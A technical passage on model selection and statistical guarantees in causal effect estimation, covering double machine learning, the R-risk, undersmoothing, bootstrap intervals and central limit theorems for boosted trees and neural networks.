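In a simulation by Cao, prediction error ranks the models wrongly for a reason other than chance. The data have 1,000 observations, ten correlated confounders and a continuous treatment with an effect of 1. Both nuisance functions contain curves and the product of two confounders, $0.3\,C_4C_5$. Cao fitted them with linear regression, an additive model (one smooth curve per confounder, no interactions) and boosted trees, then used each fit in the residual-on-residual formula. Only one version of the boosted trees used cross-fitting. The errors in the table are mean squared distances from the true functions, averaged over 500 data sets.

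| Model | Error in treatment function | Error in outcome function | Bias of the effect | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear regression | 0.121 | 0.846 | 0.107 | 19% |
| Additive model | 0.094 | 0.331 | 0.058 | 55% |
| Boosted trees, no cross-fitting | 0.169 | 0.412 | −0.012 | 88% |
| Boosted trees, cross-fitted | 0.191 | 0.470 | −0.006 | 93% |

The additive model predicted both functions best, but its interval contained the true effect in only 55% of samples, compared with 93% for the cross-fitted trees. The trees without cross-fitting also predicted better than the cross-fitted trees, because they trained on more data, but they estimated the effect worse.

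The bias formula for double machine learning explains the order. With an effect of 1 and treatment noise of variance 1, it becomes

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{\mathbb{E}[\delta_m\delta_\ell] - \mathbb{E}[\delta_m^2]}{1 + \mathbb{E}[\delta_m^2]}.$$

The average product $\mathbb{E}[\delta_m\delta_\ell]$ was 0.243 for linear regression, 0.163 for the additive model and 0.186 for the cross-fitted trees. The predicted biases are therefore

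$$\frac{0.243 - 0.121}{1.121} = 0.109, \qquad \frac{0.163 - 0.094}{1.094} = 0.063, \qquad \frac{0.186 - 0.191}{1.191} = -0.004,$$

which are close to the actual ones. The formula works less well for the trees without cross-fitting, where it accounts for about half the bias. Those trees also absorbed noise from the observations they predicted, and errors measured on new data do not include that.

The additive model's bias comes almost entirely from omitting the product $C_4C_5$. Its curves can capture about a third of the variation in $C_4C_5$ because the two confounders are correlated. The model misses the rest, which has a variance of about 0.74, in both the treatment function and the confounders' contribution to the outcome. Both errors are 0.3 times this same missing part, so their average product is $0.09 \times 0.74 = 0.067$ and the bias is $0.067/1.067 = 0.063$. A larger sample would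 not reduce the bias. With 4,000 observations the standard error would halve, and the interval would contain the truth only about 2% of the time. The boosted trees make larger errors, but their errors in the two functions are nearly unrelated and mostly cancel.

The combined loss would not have helped here. With the noise in the observed data included, it is about 2.69 for the additive model and 2.91 for both the cross-fitted trees and the linear regression. An analyst using it would choose the additive model and would see no difference between the other two, although one has a bias of 0.107 and the other −0.006.

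Cao compares families of models and keeps the trees' settings fixed throughout. The comparison is therefore a reason to worry about leaving the right kind of model out of the candidates, but it is less informative about how to choose the depth or learning rate of a boosted tree.

### The R-risk, a score aimed at the effect

The direct method, which needs only an outcome model, has a similar problem. Doutreligne and Varoquaux illustrate it with a simulated treatment that lowers the risk of death for very ill patients and does little for healthier ones. Few of the very ill go untreated. A random forest predicts deaths better overall than a linear model but estimates the effect worse, because its predictions for very ill untreated patients rely on data from treated ones. The linear model gets the shape of the relationship wrong but extrapolates better.

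Suppose that 95% of very ill patients get the treatment. The forest predicts the treated patients' risk exactly but underestimates the untreated patients' risk by 0.2. The linear model overestimates both risks by 0.05.

| | Forest | Linear model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error of the predictions, beyond noise | $0.05 \times 0.2^2 = 0.0020$ | $0.05^2 = 0.0025$ |
| Error in the effect | 0.2 | 0 |

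The forest predicts better because its large error falls on only 5% of the patients. The linear model's errors cancel when the analyst subtracts one prediction from the other.

A score for choosing models should therefore measure the error in the difference. The R-risk does so with the same residuals as double machine learning. Let $\hat\tau_f(x)$ be the effect that outcome model $f$ implies for people with characteristics $x$, let $\ell(x)$ be their average outcome and $p(x)$ their probability of treatment. Then

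$$\text{R-risk}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\big(Y - \ell(X) - (D - p(X))\,\hat\tau_f(X)\big)^2\Big].$$

Everything in this formula is either observed or a nuisance function that the analyst can estimate. To see what it measures, write the outcome as $Y = \ell(X) + (D - p(X))\,\tau(X) + \varepsilon$, where $\tau(x)$ is the true effect. The expression inside the square is then $(D - p(X))(\tau(X) - \hat\tau_f(X)) + \varepsilon$. The noise $\varepsilon$ averages to zero given $D$ and $X$, so the cross term disappears. The average of $(D - p(X))^2$ at a given $x$ is $p(x)(1 - p(x))$, and so

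$$\text{R-risk}(f) = \mathbb{E}\Big[p(X)(1 - p(X))\,\big(\tau(X) - \hat\tau_f(X)\big)^2\Big] + \text{noise that does not depend on } f.$$

The R-risk thus ranks models by their squared error on the effect, with more weight on people who could plausibly have been either treated or untreated. In the example the forest scores $0.0475 \times 0.04 = 0.0019$ and the linear model scores 0, so the R-risk correctly ranks the linear model first. In a randomised trial everyone has the same weight, so the ranking matches the ranking by true effect error.

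Reweighting the prediction error by the inverse probability of treatment, a common alternative, fixes only part of the problem. It gives the untreated 5% as much weight as the treated 95%, which would also put the linear model ahead here. But it ignores the direction of the errors. A model that is 0.05 too high for the treated and 0.05 too low for the untreated has the same reweighted error as the linear model, and its effect is wrong by 0.1. *How to select predictive models for causal inference?* (Doutreligne and Varoquaux, 2023) shows that the squared effect error is at most twice the reweighted prediction error, after subtracting noise. For the ordinary mean squared error the factor is $2/\eta$, where $\eta$ is the smallest probability of being treated or untreated. At $\eta = 0.05$ the factor is 40, so a small prediction error guarantees very little about the effect error.

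Some tests of the scores used 1,000 fully simulated data sets, with 120 candidate models for each. Others combined real health records with simulated outcomes or treatments and used 18 boosted-tree models that differed in learning rate and number of leaves. The tests measured how well each score's ranking of the models agreed with their ranking by true effect error. On average, the ordinary mean squared error was the worst score and the R-risk was the best. Reweighting the mean squared error improved it little.

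In the fully simulated data with good overlap, selecting by the R-risk gave a model whose squared effect error was 1% above the best candidate's, against 10% when selecting by mean squared error. With the boosted trees, tuning by mean squared error led to a loss of about 1% on two of the three collections of records and 20% on the third. Tuning by the R-risk reduced those losses to between 0.05% and 1%.

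The R-risk needs two extra models, but these caused fewer problems than theory suggests. Fitting them on the same data as the candidate models, with a tenth of the data kept for scoring, worked as well as fitting them on a separate part of the data. When the extra models were blends of boosted trees and linear models, the R-risk performed almost as well as if the quantities they estimate were known.

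The R-risk gives little weight to people who almost never get the treatment, so a model can score well on it while estimating their effects very poorly. Where $p(x)$ is 0.01, the weight is 0.0099, about 25 times smaller than where $p(x)$ is 0.5. All the scores did worse with poor overlap, and agreement with the true ranking (where 1 is perfect) fell from about 0.9 to 0.6 in two of the four collections. Scores that reweight by the probability of treatment did slightly better when the effect was very large compared with the variation in the baseline outcome. An older comparison by Schuler and colleagues, which Doutreligne and Varoquaux discuss, clearly favoured the R-risk in randomised data, but the mean squared error beat it in half of the set-ups with observational data.

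### What a perfect choice of settings would gain

Simulations let researchers compare these scores with an oracle, which chooses settings using the true effects. Machlanski, Samothrakis and Clarke (2023), in *Hyperparameter Tuning and Model Evaluation in Causal Effect Estimation*, did so with seven estimators and nine kinds of model on four standard benchmarks. They concluded that almost any reasonable estimator can match the best published results with the right settings, and that settings matter more than the choice of estimator or model. None of the scores usable without the true effects reliably found those settings.

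The table gives some of their results for a benchmark of 5,000 news articles. The treatment is the device a person reads on, and the outcome is the reader's simulated experience. Each pair of columns compares the settings that had the lowest prediction error to the oracle's settings.

| Estimator | Average effect, prediction-tuned | Average effect, oracle | Individual effects, prediction-tuned | Individual effects, oracle |
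|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate outcome models for treated and untreated | 0.193 | 0.007 | 1.59 | 1.55 |
| Doubly robust (orthogonal score) | 0.140 | 0.006 | 1.69 | 1.62 |
| Double machine learning | 0.392 | 0.003 | 2.49 | 2.06 |
| Two neural networks, one per group | 0.714 | 0.000 | 3.91 | 2.31 |

The columns for individual effects give the root mean squared error over people. Tuning for prediction raises this error by 3% for separate outcome models and 4% for the doubly robust estimator, but by 21% for double machine learning and 69% for the neural networks. For the average effect, tuning for prediction gives an error more than 20 times the oracle's in every row.

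The gap for the average effect overstates what better tuning could achieve, because an oracle choosing among many candidates will find one that is close to the true value by chance. If 100 equally good models had independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.2, the smallest error among them would typically be about 0.0025. Real candidates are not independent, but the same effect occurs, and no score computed from data could identify the model that was right by chance. A model is much less likely to get thousands of individual effects right by accident, so the right-hand columns are the better measure.

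Their results also somewhat weaken the case for the R-risk, which they used in a rescaled form called the R-score. On the news data, it did slightly worse than plain prediction error for the average effect with the doubly robust estimator (0.166 against 0.140) and clearly worse with double machine learning (0.587 against 0.392). On a benchmark built from a trial of childcare for premature infants, another score did better. It pairs each person with the most similar person who had the other treatment and uses the difference in their outcomes as a stand-in for the true effect. With kernel ridge regression, a smooth and flexible method, this score picked settings with an individual error of 0.75, against 1.40 for the R-score and 0.65 for the oracle. However, each benchmark had only ten versions, and the uncertainty in these averages is large. Doutreligne and Varoquaux used thousands of data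 sets, which makes their average ranking more reliable, but it may not hold in a particular application.

Tuning for prediction gives better effect estimates than tuning badly, whichever score is best. When Bach and colleagues chose learners by the combined loss, their error on the competition data was 2.9 times that of an estimator that knew the nuisance functions, compared with 9.3 times for an untuned random forest.

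### Why the best smoothing for prediction can be too strong

There is also a theoretical reason for the gap when tuning the penalty within a single kind of model. The penalty that predicts best balances bias against variance at each point. An effect estimate averages over many points, so the random errors of the two nuisance models mostly cancel, but the bias from shrinkage does not.

Take $n$ observations to train on, another $n$ for the effect, and $k$ uncorrelated confounders, each with variance 1. Every confounder has a small influence on the treatment and the same influence on the outcome, and together they contribute a variance of 1 to each. All the noise has variance 1 as well. Ridge regression then multiplies each estimated coefficient by some factor $s$ below 1, and the mean squared error of the treatment model is about

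$$(1-s)^2 + s^2\,\frac{k}{n}.$$

The first term is the bias from shrinking and the second is the noise in $k$ estimated coefficients. Their sum is smallest at $s = 1/(1 + k/n)$. But the noise in the treatment model comes from $V$ and the noise in the estimated $g$ comes from $U$. Because these are independent, the product of the two noises averages to zero, and the bias of the effect estimate is proportional to $(1-s)^2$ alone. That bias keeps falling as shrinkage weakens and is smallest with no penalty.

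With 10,000 observations and 1,000 confounders, the numbers are as follows.

| Ridge penalty, as a share of $n$ | Error of the treatment model | Bias of the effect | Standard deviation of the estimate | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 (best for prediction) | 0.091 | 0.0076 | 0.0103 | 89% |
| 0.05 | 0.093 | 0.0021 | 0.0104 | 94.5% |
| 0 | 0.100 | 0 | 0.0104 | 95% |

Halving the penalty raises the prediction error by only 2% and removes nearly three quarters of the bias. Statisticians call this undersmoothing. The prediction-optimal penalty becomes more harmful as the sample grows if the number of confounders grows in proportion. With 100,000 observations and 10,000 confounders, the bias is still 0.0076 but the standard error is about a third as large, so coverage drops to 36%.

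In this regime, no estimator recovers the nuisance functions exactly, however large the sample, unless the problem has some special structure, such as most confounders being irrelevant. Without such structure, the usual guarantees for double machine learning do not apply. McGrath, Mukherjee and colleagues (2025) analyse this regime for ridge regression in *Optimal Nuisance Function Tuning for Estimating a Doubly Robust Functional*. Their target is the average covariance between treatment and outcome among people with the same confounder values. Dividing that covariance by the variance of the treatment residuals gives the effect in the partially linear model.

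They first remove the shrinkage bias. When inputs are independent and the ratio of inputs to observations is known, random matrix theory gives a formula for the shrinkage with no unknown quantities, so the analyst can compute it and correct for it. The corrected estimate is accurate to the usual order of $1/\sqrt n$ for any positive penalty. The penalty still affects how much the estimate varies, because the product of the two models' errors no longer becomes negligible as the sample grows. In the example above, that product accounts for most of the standard deviation's excess over 0.0100.

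McGrath and colleagues then derived the variance of the effect estimate as a function of the penalty, and found that the penalty with the lowest variance differs from the one that predicts best. The two penalties also differed in simulations with 1,000 inputs and 500 observations in each part of the data, for three estimators and whether or not the two nuisance models shared training data. An analyst can choose the lowest-variance penalty without knowing the true effect, by using a bootstrap to estimate the variance at each penalty.

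The ridge analysis shows that the two optimal penalties differ, but not that the prediction-optimal one is always stronger. The argument for weaker smoothing applies to estimates made without the bias correction, like those in the table. The results also depend on linear relationships and, for the variance formulas, on independent, normally distributed inputs. They do not transfer directly to trees or neural networks, which have no formula for the shrinkage.

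Cao suggests that an analyst might also look at stability, meaning how much the fitted nuisance functions change between training samples. This is sensible, since scatter in the treatment model can bias the estimated effect, but Cao did not test it, and stability alone would be a poor target for tuning. In the ridge example, more shrinkage always makes the fitted function more stable but also makes the bias worse. In Cao's own simulation, linear regression has so few coefficients that variation between samples accounts for only about a tenth of its error in the treatment function, and the rest would be the same in every sample. Choosing models by stability would therefore favour linear regression, which had the largest bias of all the models. Stability could be useful for choosing among models that already predict about equally well and can represent interactions.

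### Whether the interval holds

Tuning for prediction does worst on coverage. Bach and colleagues report coverage for each process, including six where the treatment had a constant effect or none. The constant-effect version of double machine learning has the right form for those six, so any shortfall comes from the nuisance models or the standard errors. With tuning on the full sample, its 95% intervals in these processes contained the truth on average in about 70% of runs for random forests, 77% for boosted trees, 80% for the automated search and 82% for the lasso. Untuned linear regression reached 84%.

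Results varied widely around these averages. In one linear process, coverage was at least 95% for every learner. In another, where only a few of the 200 confounders mattered, it was 31% for the forest and 75% for the lasso. The tuned forest overestimated the effect there by 0.18, more than twice the standard deviation of its estimates.

Confidence intervals can have low coverage because the estimate is biased or because its standard errors are too small, and both problems occur in Cao's results. The additive model's standard errors were accurate, but its estimate was biased by 1.8 standard errors. A normal distribution shifted by that amount gives a coverage of about 56%, close to the observed 55%. The cross-fitted trees had negligible bias, but their standard errors were 10% too small. That reduces the coverage of a nominal 95% interval to about 92%, again close to the observed figure. The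 analyst could not have detected either problem from prediction error.

### Why the gap looked small before

Pichler and Hartig's reassuring result is compatible with all of this, because their simulations lacked most of the conditions that open the gap.

The relationships were linear, so there were no interactions for a model to miss. All the candidate models could represent the true relationships, and tuning decided only how strongly to regularize them. In Cao's simulation, by contrast, the additive model's bias would essentially disappear if the two nuisance functions did not share the product $C_4C_5$.

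Their inputs were also only weakly correlated in the tuning experiment, which for a continuous treatment is the equivalent of good overlap. The confounders leave most of the treatment's variation unexplained, and this makes the effect easier to estimate. Cao ran a second version of the simulation in which people belonged to clusters, and the clusters raised the treatment's unexplained variance from 1 to 1.64. The additive model's bias fell from 0.058 to 0.035 and its coverage rose from 55% to 86%, although it predicted both functions slightly worse.

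The kind of effect being estimated also matters. Pichler and Hartig estimated one average slope, whereas Doutreligne and Varoquaux scored models on the effect for each kind of person. Errors for different people can cancel only in the average, so ranking models by prediction error is less reliable for the separate effects, especially in groups where nearly everybody or nearly nobody gets the treatment.

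Pichler and Hartig compared the size of the errors, not the coverage of intervals. With 50 observations and 100 inputs, most of the error in an effect estimate is random scatter, so a penalty that reduces scatter improves both the prediction and the estimate, and the bias it introduces adds little to the total error. In larger samples the bias matters more. Tuning for prediction is reasonable for an analyst with 50 observations who wants a good guess at the effect, but riskier for one with 10,000 observations who wants to report a 95% interval.

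The gap between the settings that predict best and those that estimate effects best may not be small, even under favourable conditions. Doutreligne and Varoquaux fitted boosted trees to health records, all from one flexible family and differing only in two settings, which is close to the situation Pichler and Hartig had in mind. Choosing among them by mean squared error still made the effect estimates substantially worse on one of the three collections.

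## Guarantees for effects read directly from boosted trees and neural networks

Pichler and Hartig suggest that analysts could get confidence intervals and p-values for an average conditional effect by bootstrapping, which means refitting the model to many resampled copies of the data. They did not test the coverage of such intervals, and they say that researchers still need to find suitable statistical guarantees for effects estimated this way. Their simulations show how far the estimates fell from the truth in a few set-ups, whereas a guarantee would be a proof that the method works for all data that meet stated conditions.

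### What a guarantee consists of

For an estimate $\hat\theta$ of an effect $\theta$ from $n$ observations, a full guarantee has five parts.

1. The estimate converges to the true effect as the sample grows.
2. It does so at a known rate, ideally $1/\sqrt n$, so that four times the data halves the error.
3. The error, scaled up by that rate, has a known limiting distribution, usually a normal one.
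4. The analyst can estimate the variance of that distribution from the data.
5. The bias shrinks faster than the standard error, so that intervals are centred in the right place.

Statisticians usually prove all this by showing that the estimate is asymptotically linear, meaning that

$$\hat\theta - \theta = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^n \varphi(W_i) + R_n, \qquad \sqrt n\,R_n \to 0,$$

where $W_i$ is the data on person $i$ and $\varphi$ is a function that averages to zero. The sum is an average of independent terms, so it is approximately normal in large samples, and the variance of $\varphi$ gives the standard error. Regularisation bias ends up in $R_n$, which is why the condition on $R_n$ is the hard part for flexible models.

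*Kernel Debiased Plug-in Estimation* (2023) also requires regularity, meaning that the estimator's limiting distribution varies smoothly with the distribution that generated the data. Without regularity, intervals can be correct in large samples for any fixed effect and still fail for effects that the sample can barely detect. This can happen with methods such as the lasso that set small estimates to zero.

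Ordinary regression has all five properties if its formula is right, it includes the correct adjustment variables, the observations are independent, no input is an exact combination of the others, and extreme values are not too common. Its estimate is then unbiased at every sample size. The textbook standard error also assumes that the noise has the same variance everywhere, but a robust version does not. When the formula is wrong, regression has the same properties for a different quantity, the coefficient of the best linear approximation. In the earlier example where treatment and outcome both followed $L^2$, that coefficient was 0.67 although the effect was zero.

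### Bootstrapping a fitted model

To bootstrap an average conditional effect, the analyst draws $n$ rows from the data with replacement, refits the model, recomputes the effect, and repeats this perhaps a thousand times. The standard deviation of the recomputed effects estimates the standard error.

Suppose the true effect is 1.0, and regularisation lowers the estimate to 0.9 on average, with a standard error of 0.05. This happens in a ridge regression on one standardised input if the penalty multiplies the ordinary regression coefficient by 0.9. In a sample where the ordinary coefficient is 0.98, the ridge estimate is 0.882. Ordinary coefficients from resampled data scatter around 0.98, and the penalty shrinks them by the same factor, so the resampled ridge estimates have the right spread but are centred on the original biased estimate of 0.882. The 95% interval from these estimates runs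 from 0.78 to 0.98 and misses the true effect.

The bias is two standard errors, so the interval contains the truth when a standard normal variable falls between 0.04 and 3.96, which happens in 48% of samples. More data lowers the coverage if the bias shrinks like $n^{-1/4}$. Four times the data halves the standard error to 0.025 but only lowers the bias to 0.071, so coverage falls to 19%.

| Sample size | Bias | Standard error | Coverage | Coverage if the bias shrank like $1/n$ |
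|---|---|---|---|---|
| $n$ | −0.100 | 0.050 | 48% | 48% |
| $4n$ | −0.071 | 0.025 | 19% | 83% |
| $16n$ | −0.050 | 0.0125 | 2% | 92% |

A ridge penalty that stays fixed as the sample grows produces the harmless kind of bias in the last column. Models that have to learn an unknown curve from the data usually have bias that shrinks more slowly.

Tang and Westling (2024), in *Consistency of the bootstrap for asymptotically linear estimators based on machine learning*, compare several ways to turn bootstrap estimates into an interval. The Wald interval adds and subtracts 1.96 bootstrap standard deviations from the original estimate, and Efron's percentile interval takes the middle 95% of the bootstrap estimates. Neither can generally correct a bias. The reverse percentile interval takes the differences between the bootstrap estimates and the original estimate and subtracts them from the original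 estimate. This can remove the bias if the bootstrap estimates are biased relative to the original estimate by about as much as the original is biased relative to the truth.

Resampling rows does not reproduce the bias in the ridge example, because the refits centre on the original estimate. The analyst could instead simulate new outcomes from the fitted model. The true effect in the simulated data is 0.9, and ridge regression estimates it as 0.81. This shift of −0.09 is close to the real bias of −0.10, so the reverse percentile interval is centred on 0.99 on average and its coverage is about 92%. Efron's interval is centred on 0.81, and its coverage is about 2%.

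This correction works so well because ridge regression with one input shrinks every effect by the same proportion, whereas the bias of a forest or a neural network depends on the shape of the function it is learning. A regularised fit is usually smoother than the true function, so data simulated from it would be easier to learn than the real data, and the correction would probably be too small.

Tang and Westling study a standard test problem, estimating the average height of a probability density with a kernel smoother. For a density with two derivatives, the simple plug-in estimate is asymptotically linear only when there is one variable, but reverse percentile bootstrap intervals are valid with up to three. The analyst must still smooth less than is best for estimating the density itself, because the smoothing width has to shrink faster than $n^{-1/4}$, while the best width for the density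 with one variable shrinks like $n^{-1/5}$.

Resampling also interferes with tuning. If an analyst draws a bootstrap sample and holds out a fifth of it for early stopping, about 55% of the held-out rows will have an identical copy in the training part. Memorising the training data then lowers the held-out error, so training goes on too long. Tang and Westling suggest keeping the settings chosen on the original data, or drawing the bootstrap samples from a smoothed distribution, which produces no duplicates. Resampling only the observations over which the slopes are averaged, without refitting the model, saves time but ignores the uncertainty in the model. For example, if the fitted function is a straight line, every observation has the same slope and the interval has zero width.

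### A central limit theorem for boosting

The alternative to resampling is to derive the distribution of the estimate mathematically. This is difficult for boosted trees because each tree depends on all the earlier ones and ordinary boosting eventually fits the noise, so the result depends on when the analyst stops adding trees.

Zhou and Hooker (2018), in *Boulevard*, solved this by changing the algorithm. Ordinary boosting adds a fraction $\lambda$ of each new tree to the running prediction. Boulevard averages the trees instead:

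$$\hat f_b = \frac{b-1}{b}\,\hat f_{b-1} + \frac{\lambda}{b}\,t_b = \frac{\lambda}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b} t_i,$$

where $t_b$ is a tree fitted to the residuals $y - \hat f_{b-1}$. Suppose the signal at some point is 1, $\lambda$ is 0.8, and each tree perfectly reproduces the residual it is given. The first tree predicts 1, which makes the running prediction 0.8. The second predicts the remaining 0.2, and the prediction becomes $0.8 \times 1.2/2 = 0.48$. The next two values are 0.46 and 0.45, and the sequence settles at

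$$\frac{\lambda}{1+\lambda} = 0.444.$$

The procedure therefore recovers less than half of the signal, so Zhou and Hooker multiply the final prediction by $(1+\lambda)/\lambda$ to correct for this. But it converges to a fixed limit however long the analyst keeps boosting, so early stopping is unnecessary.

That limit has an explicit formula. Let $K$ be the matrix whose entry $(i,j)$ is the average weight of observation $j$ in a tree's prediction for observation $i$, and let $k(x)$ hold the same weights for a new point $x$. Then

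$$\hat f(x) = k(x)^\top\left(\tfrac{1}{\lambda}I + K\right)^{-1}y = \sum_i r_i(x)\,y_i.$$

This is a ridge regression in which two observations count as similar if they often share a leaf. The prediction is a weighted sum of the outcomes. If the weights do not depend on the noise in the outcomes and no single weight dominates, the central limit theorem implies that the rescaled prediction is approximately normal around the true value $f(x)$.

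The first condition rules out the usual way of growing trees. Zhou and Hooker require a stronger form of honesty than Wager and Athey's causal trees do, because it must hold across the whole ensemble and not just within each tree. An analyst can satisfy this by choosing splits at random or using separate data. The distribution of tree shapes must also stop changing after some round. Finally, as the sample size $n$ grows, the width of the leaves must fall at least as fast as $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, where $d$ is the number of inputs. With five inputs and 10,000 observations, each leaf would hold around five observations.

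Such small leaves keep the bias below the standard error, but the estimates converge very slowly. The bias is roughly proportional to the leaf width, $n^{-1/(d+1)}$, and the standard error falls like $n^{-1/(2(d+1))}$. With five inputs, these rates are $n^{-1/6}$ and $n^{-1/12}$, ignoring logarithmic factors. Halving either the standard error or the ratio of bias to standard error would take 4,096 times as much data.

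In simulations, Zhou and Hooker drew 1,000 samples of 1,000 observations with five inputs, fitted 2,000 trees to each sample, and recorded the predictions at ten points. For four kinds of noise, a statistical test could not distinguish the predictions' distributions from normal ones. But the predictions were visibly biased, which they attribute to the small samples and to test points near the edge of the data.

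They also built "reproduction intervals", which estimate where the prediction would fall if someone repeated the analysis on a new sample. Two analyses with the same bias can give similar results that are both wrong, so these intervals have the same weakness as the simple bootstrap.

### Dropout, parallel trees and intervals

*Statistical Inference for Gradient Boosting Regression* (Fang, Tan and Hooker, 2025) improves on Boulevard in two ways, one of which is dropout. When computing the residuals for a new tree, the algorithm leaves out each earlier tree with probability $p$, so the new tree has more signal to fit. With $q = 1-p$, the recovered share of the signal rises to $\lambda/(1+\lambda q)$. At $\lambda = 1$, a dropout rate of 95% raises this share from 50% to 95%. The final prediction then needs less rescaling, so its variance is about 3.6 times smaller than Boulevard's, and the reduction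 can approach a factor of 4.

This gain comes from making the method less like boosting. If the algorithm drops almost all earlier trees, each new tree is fitted to nearly the original outcomes, and with $\lambda = 1$ the average of those trees is a random forest.

The other change is to grow several trees in parallel in each round. With ten trees per round, each is fitted to what remains after subtracting the averages of the earlier trees in the other nine positions. Each position converges to a tenth of the signal, so their sum recovers all of it without rescaling. The proof for this version also requires trees that split at the median.

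The theorem leads directly to intervals. The confidence interval for the true value at $x$ is

$$\hat f(x) \pm 1.96\,\hat\sigma\,\lVert \hat r(x)\rVert,$$

after any rescaling, where $\hat\sigma$ is the noise level estimated on held-out data and $\lVert \hat r(x)\rVert$ is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. If the noise level is 1 and the prediction is an equal average of 100 outcomes, this is $\pm 0.196$. The prediction interval, which should contain a new outcome at $x$, replaces $\lVert \hat r(x)\rVert$ with $\sqrt{1 + \lVert \hat r(x)\rVert^2}$ and is ten times as wide. Fang and colleagues use an approximation based on a subsample of the data to avoid inverting a matrix with a row for every observation.

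Their test of variable importance fits one model to half of the data using all the variables, and another to the other half without the variables being tested. It then compares the two models' predictions at a set of held-out points. If the omitted variables do not matter, the differences should be no larger than noise would produce, which the test checks with a chi-squared statistic. In simulations with the function $4x_1 - x_2^2$ plus a multiple of $x_3$, the test controlled false positives, and its power to detect $x_3$ rose quickly with the sample size. But each error rate came from 30 trials, which is too few to tell a 5% rate from a 10% one.

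A positive result means that a variable improves the prediction given the others. In the smoking example, lost lung volume would easily pass this test. With the right adjustment set, a positive result is evidence that the variable has some effect, but the test does not estimate the size of that effect.

Fang and colleagues tested the intervals on a curved function with an interaction, using 30 fitted models and 100 test points. Prediction intervals did well, helped by an adjustment that widens or narrows them until they have the right coverage on held-out outcomes. The share of confidence intervals containing the true value was about right when averaged over the test points, but not at individual points over repeated samples. Only the second measure is coverage in the usual sense, and analysts cannot check it on real data because the true function is unknown. Reproduction intervals also missed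 their target coverage, and other settings gave intervals that were too wide or too narrow.

On nine real data sets, the new algorithms predicted about as well as their competitors, with no overall winner. XGBoost was consistently strong, and the parallel version was sometimes unstable.

### From a predicted value to an effect

These theorems concern the predicted value at one point, and an average conditional effect is a different quantity. It is still possible to work out how much of the argument carries over. Each Boulevard prediction is a weighted sum of outcomes, so the average of the slopes is one too, with weights

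$$w_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{r_j(x_i + h) - r_j(x_i)}{h},$$

where $x_i + h$ means that only the variable of interest increases. Given the tree structures, the noise in this sum has variance $\sigma^2\sum_j w_j^2$, which the analyst can estimate, and it should be approximately normal if no weight dominates.

The difficulty is again the bias. An average over the whole sample should have a standard error of order $n^{-1/2}$, so the bias has to be smaller than that. For a single prediction with five inputs, the bias only has to be smaller than $n^{-1/12}$. The leaf sizes in the theorem keep it to at most about $n^{-1/6}$, which is small enough for a single prediction but not for the average. With a million observations and all constants equal to 1, the standard error of the average effect is 0.001 and the bound on the bias is 0.1. The biases at different points may partly cancel in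 the average, but the theorems do not show that they do.

*Statistical Inference for Explainable Boosting Machines* (2026) comes closer to a guarantee for effects. It proves central limit theorems for Boulevard-style boosting in which each tree uses a single variable, so the model is a sum of one curve per variable. If the true relationship is also such a sum and the variables satisfy the backdoor criterion, each variable's curve shows its effect. One version of the algorithm recovers the full signal only if the signals of different variables do not overlap in large samples. The researchers acknowledge that critics may call this unrealistic, and offer another version with a weaker condition. I expect any condition of this kind to be hardest to satisfy when causes are strongly correlated, which is also when spillover is worst.

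None of these results applies to XGBoost as people normally use it. XGBoost chooses splits using the same outcomes it uses to calculate leaf values, adds trees instead of averaging them, and usually stops early. In 2025, Fang and colleagues described the Boulevard approach as the only available basis for this kind of inference in boosting.

Dombry and Duchamps (2026), in *A functional central limit theorem for kernel gradient flow*, have since proved a result for boosting that adds trees in the ordinary way. They let the learning rate go to zero while the number of rounds increases to match. The trees' splits are drawn at random from a set of candidates, with better splits more likely, and may depend on the outcomes. The difference between the fitted function after training time $t$ and its large-sample limit shrinks like $1/\sqrt n$ and is approximately normal.

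That limit is the function boosting would produce after the same training time with unlimited data, which is generally not the true function. The theorem therefore gives the rate and limiting distribution but, like the bootstrap, does not account for regularisation bias.

### Slopes from neural networks

Guarantees about a neural network's weights make little sense because many different sets of weights describe the same function. For example, swapping two hidden neurons, together with their connections, changes the weights but not the predictions. *Asymptotic Properties of Neural Network Sieve Estimators* (2019) simulates data from a network with two hidden neurons and finds the original weights hard to recover even after 30,000 training steps. Its theory is therefore about the fitted function. It uses a sieve, a family of networks that grows with the sample at a controlled rate, and proves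 that a plug-in statistic computed from the fitted function is asymptotically normal.

An average slope is a promising target for results of this kind, although the slope at a single point is not. Adding the tiny wiggle $0.01\sin(100x)$ to a function changes its value by at most 0.01 but can change its slope by 1. Over a smooth distribution of $x$, those changes in slope cancel almost perfectly. In general, if $x$ has density $p$ and the density falls to zero at the edges,

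$$\mathbb{E}[f'(X)] = -\,\mathbb{E}\!\left[f(X)\,\frac{p'(X)}{p(X)}\right],$$

so the average slope depends only on the values of the function. A network that gets the values right will also get the average slope right, even if its local slopes are poor.

An ideal fit can also have a negligible bias without any correction. If a network has the smallest squared error in its family, no small change can improve it. For every direction $h$ in which the fitted function could change, this means that

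$$\frac1n\sum_i \big(Y_i - \hat f(X_i)\big)\,h(X_i) = 0.$$

The correction that double machine learning makes to an average slope is a sum of this form, with $h$ proportional to the treatment residual in the normal case. If the network can change in the direction $h$, the correction is already zero. Ordinary regression on the right variables has this property because the residual from a linear treatment model is a linear function of the inputs.

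Analysts train networks with penalties, dropout or early stopping instead of fully minimizing squared error on the training data, so the sum above is generally not zero. In the ridge example, the coefficient was 0.9 and ordinary regression would have given 1.0. The average of residual times input is 0.1, which is the whole bias.

Early stopping can leave a bias like this, as Pichler and Hartig suspected, even when the held-out error seems to have stopped falling. Suppose the two inputs have a correlation of 0.9 and true effects of 1 and 0, the noise has variance 1, and an analyst fits a linear model to 10,000 observations by gradient descent in small steps. At a training time of 23 (the number of steps multiplied by the learning rate), the estimates average 0.95 and 0.05. The bias is about 2.4 standard errors, so a 95% interval for the first effect contains the true value only about a third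 of the time.

Training to convergence would reduce the squared prediction error by only about 0.0005. With 2,000 held-out observations, chance shifts the measured difference by about 0.001, so the analyst has little reason to continue training. But the training time would have to more than double, to about 54, to reduce the bias to a tenth of a standard error.

Dombry and Duchamps also cover kernel gradient flow, a common idealisation of how a very wide network trains. The normal limit is again centred on the unfinished fit. With one standardised input, a linear kernel and a true effect of 1, the fitted slope after training time $t$ is $1 - e^{-t}$, or 0.9 at $t = 2.3$. Their theorem correctly describes the scatter around 0.9, but an interval based on it would have the same coverage problem as in the bootstrap example.

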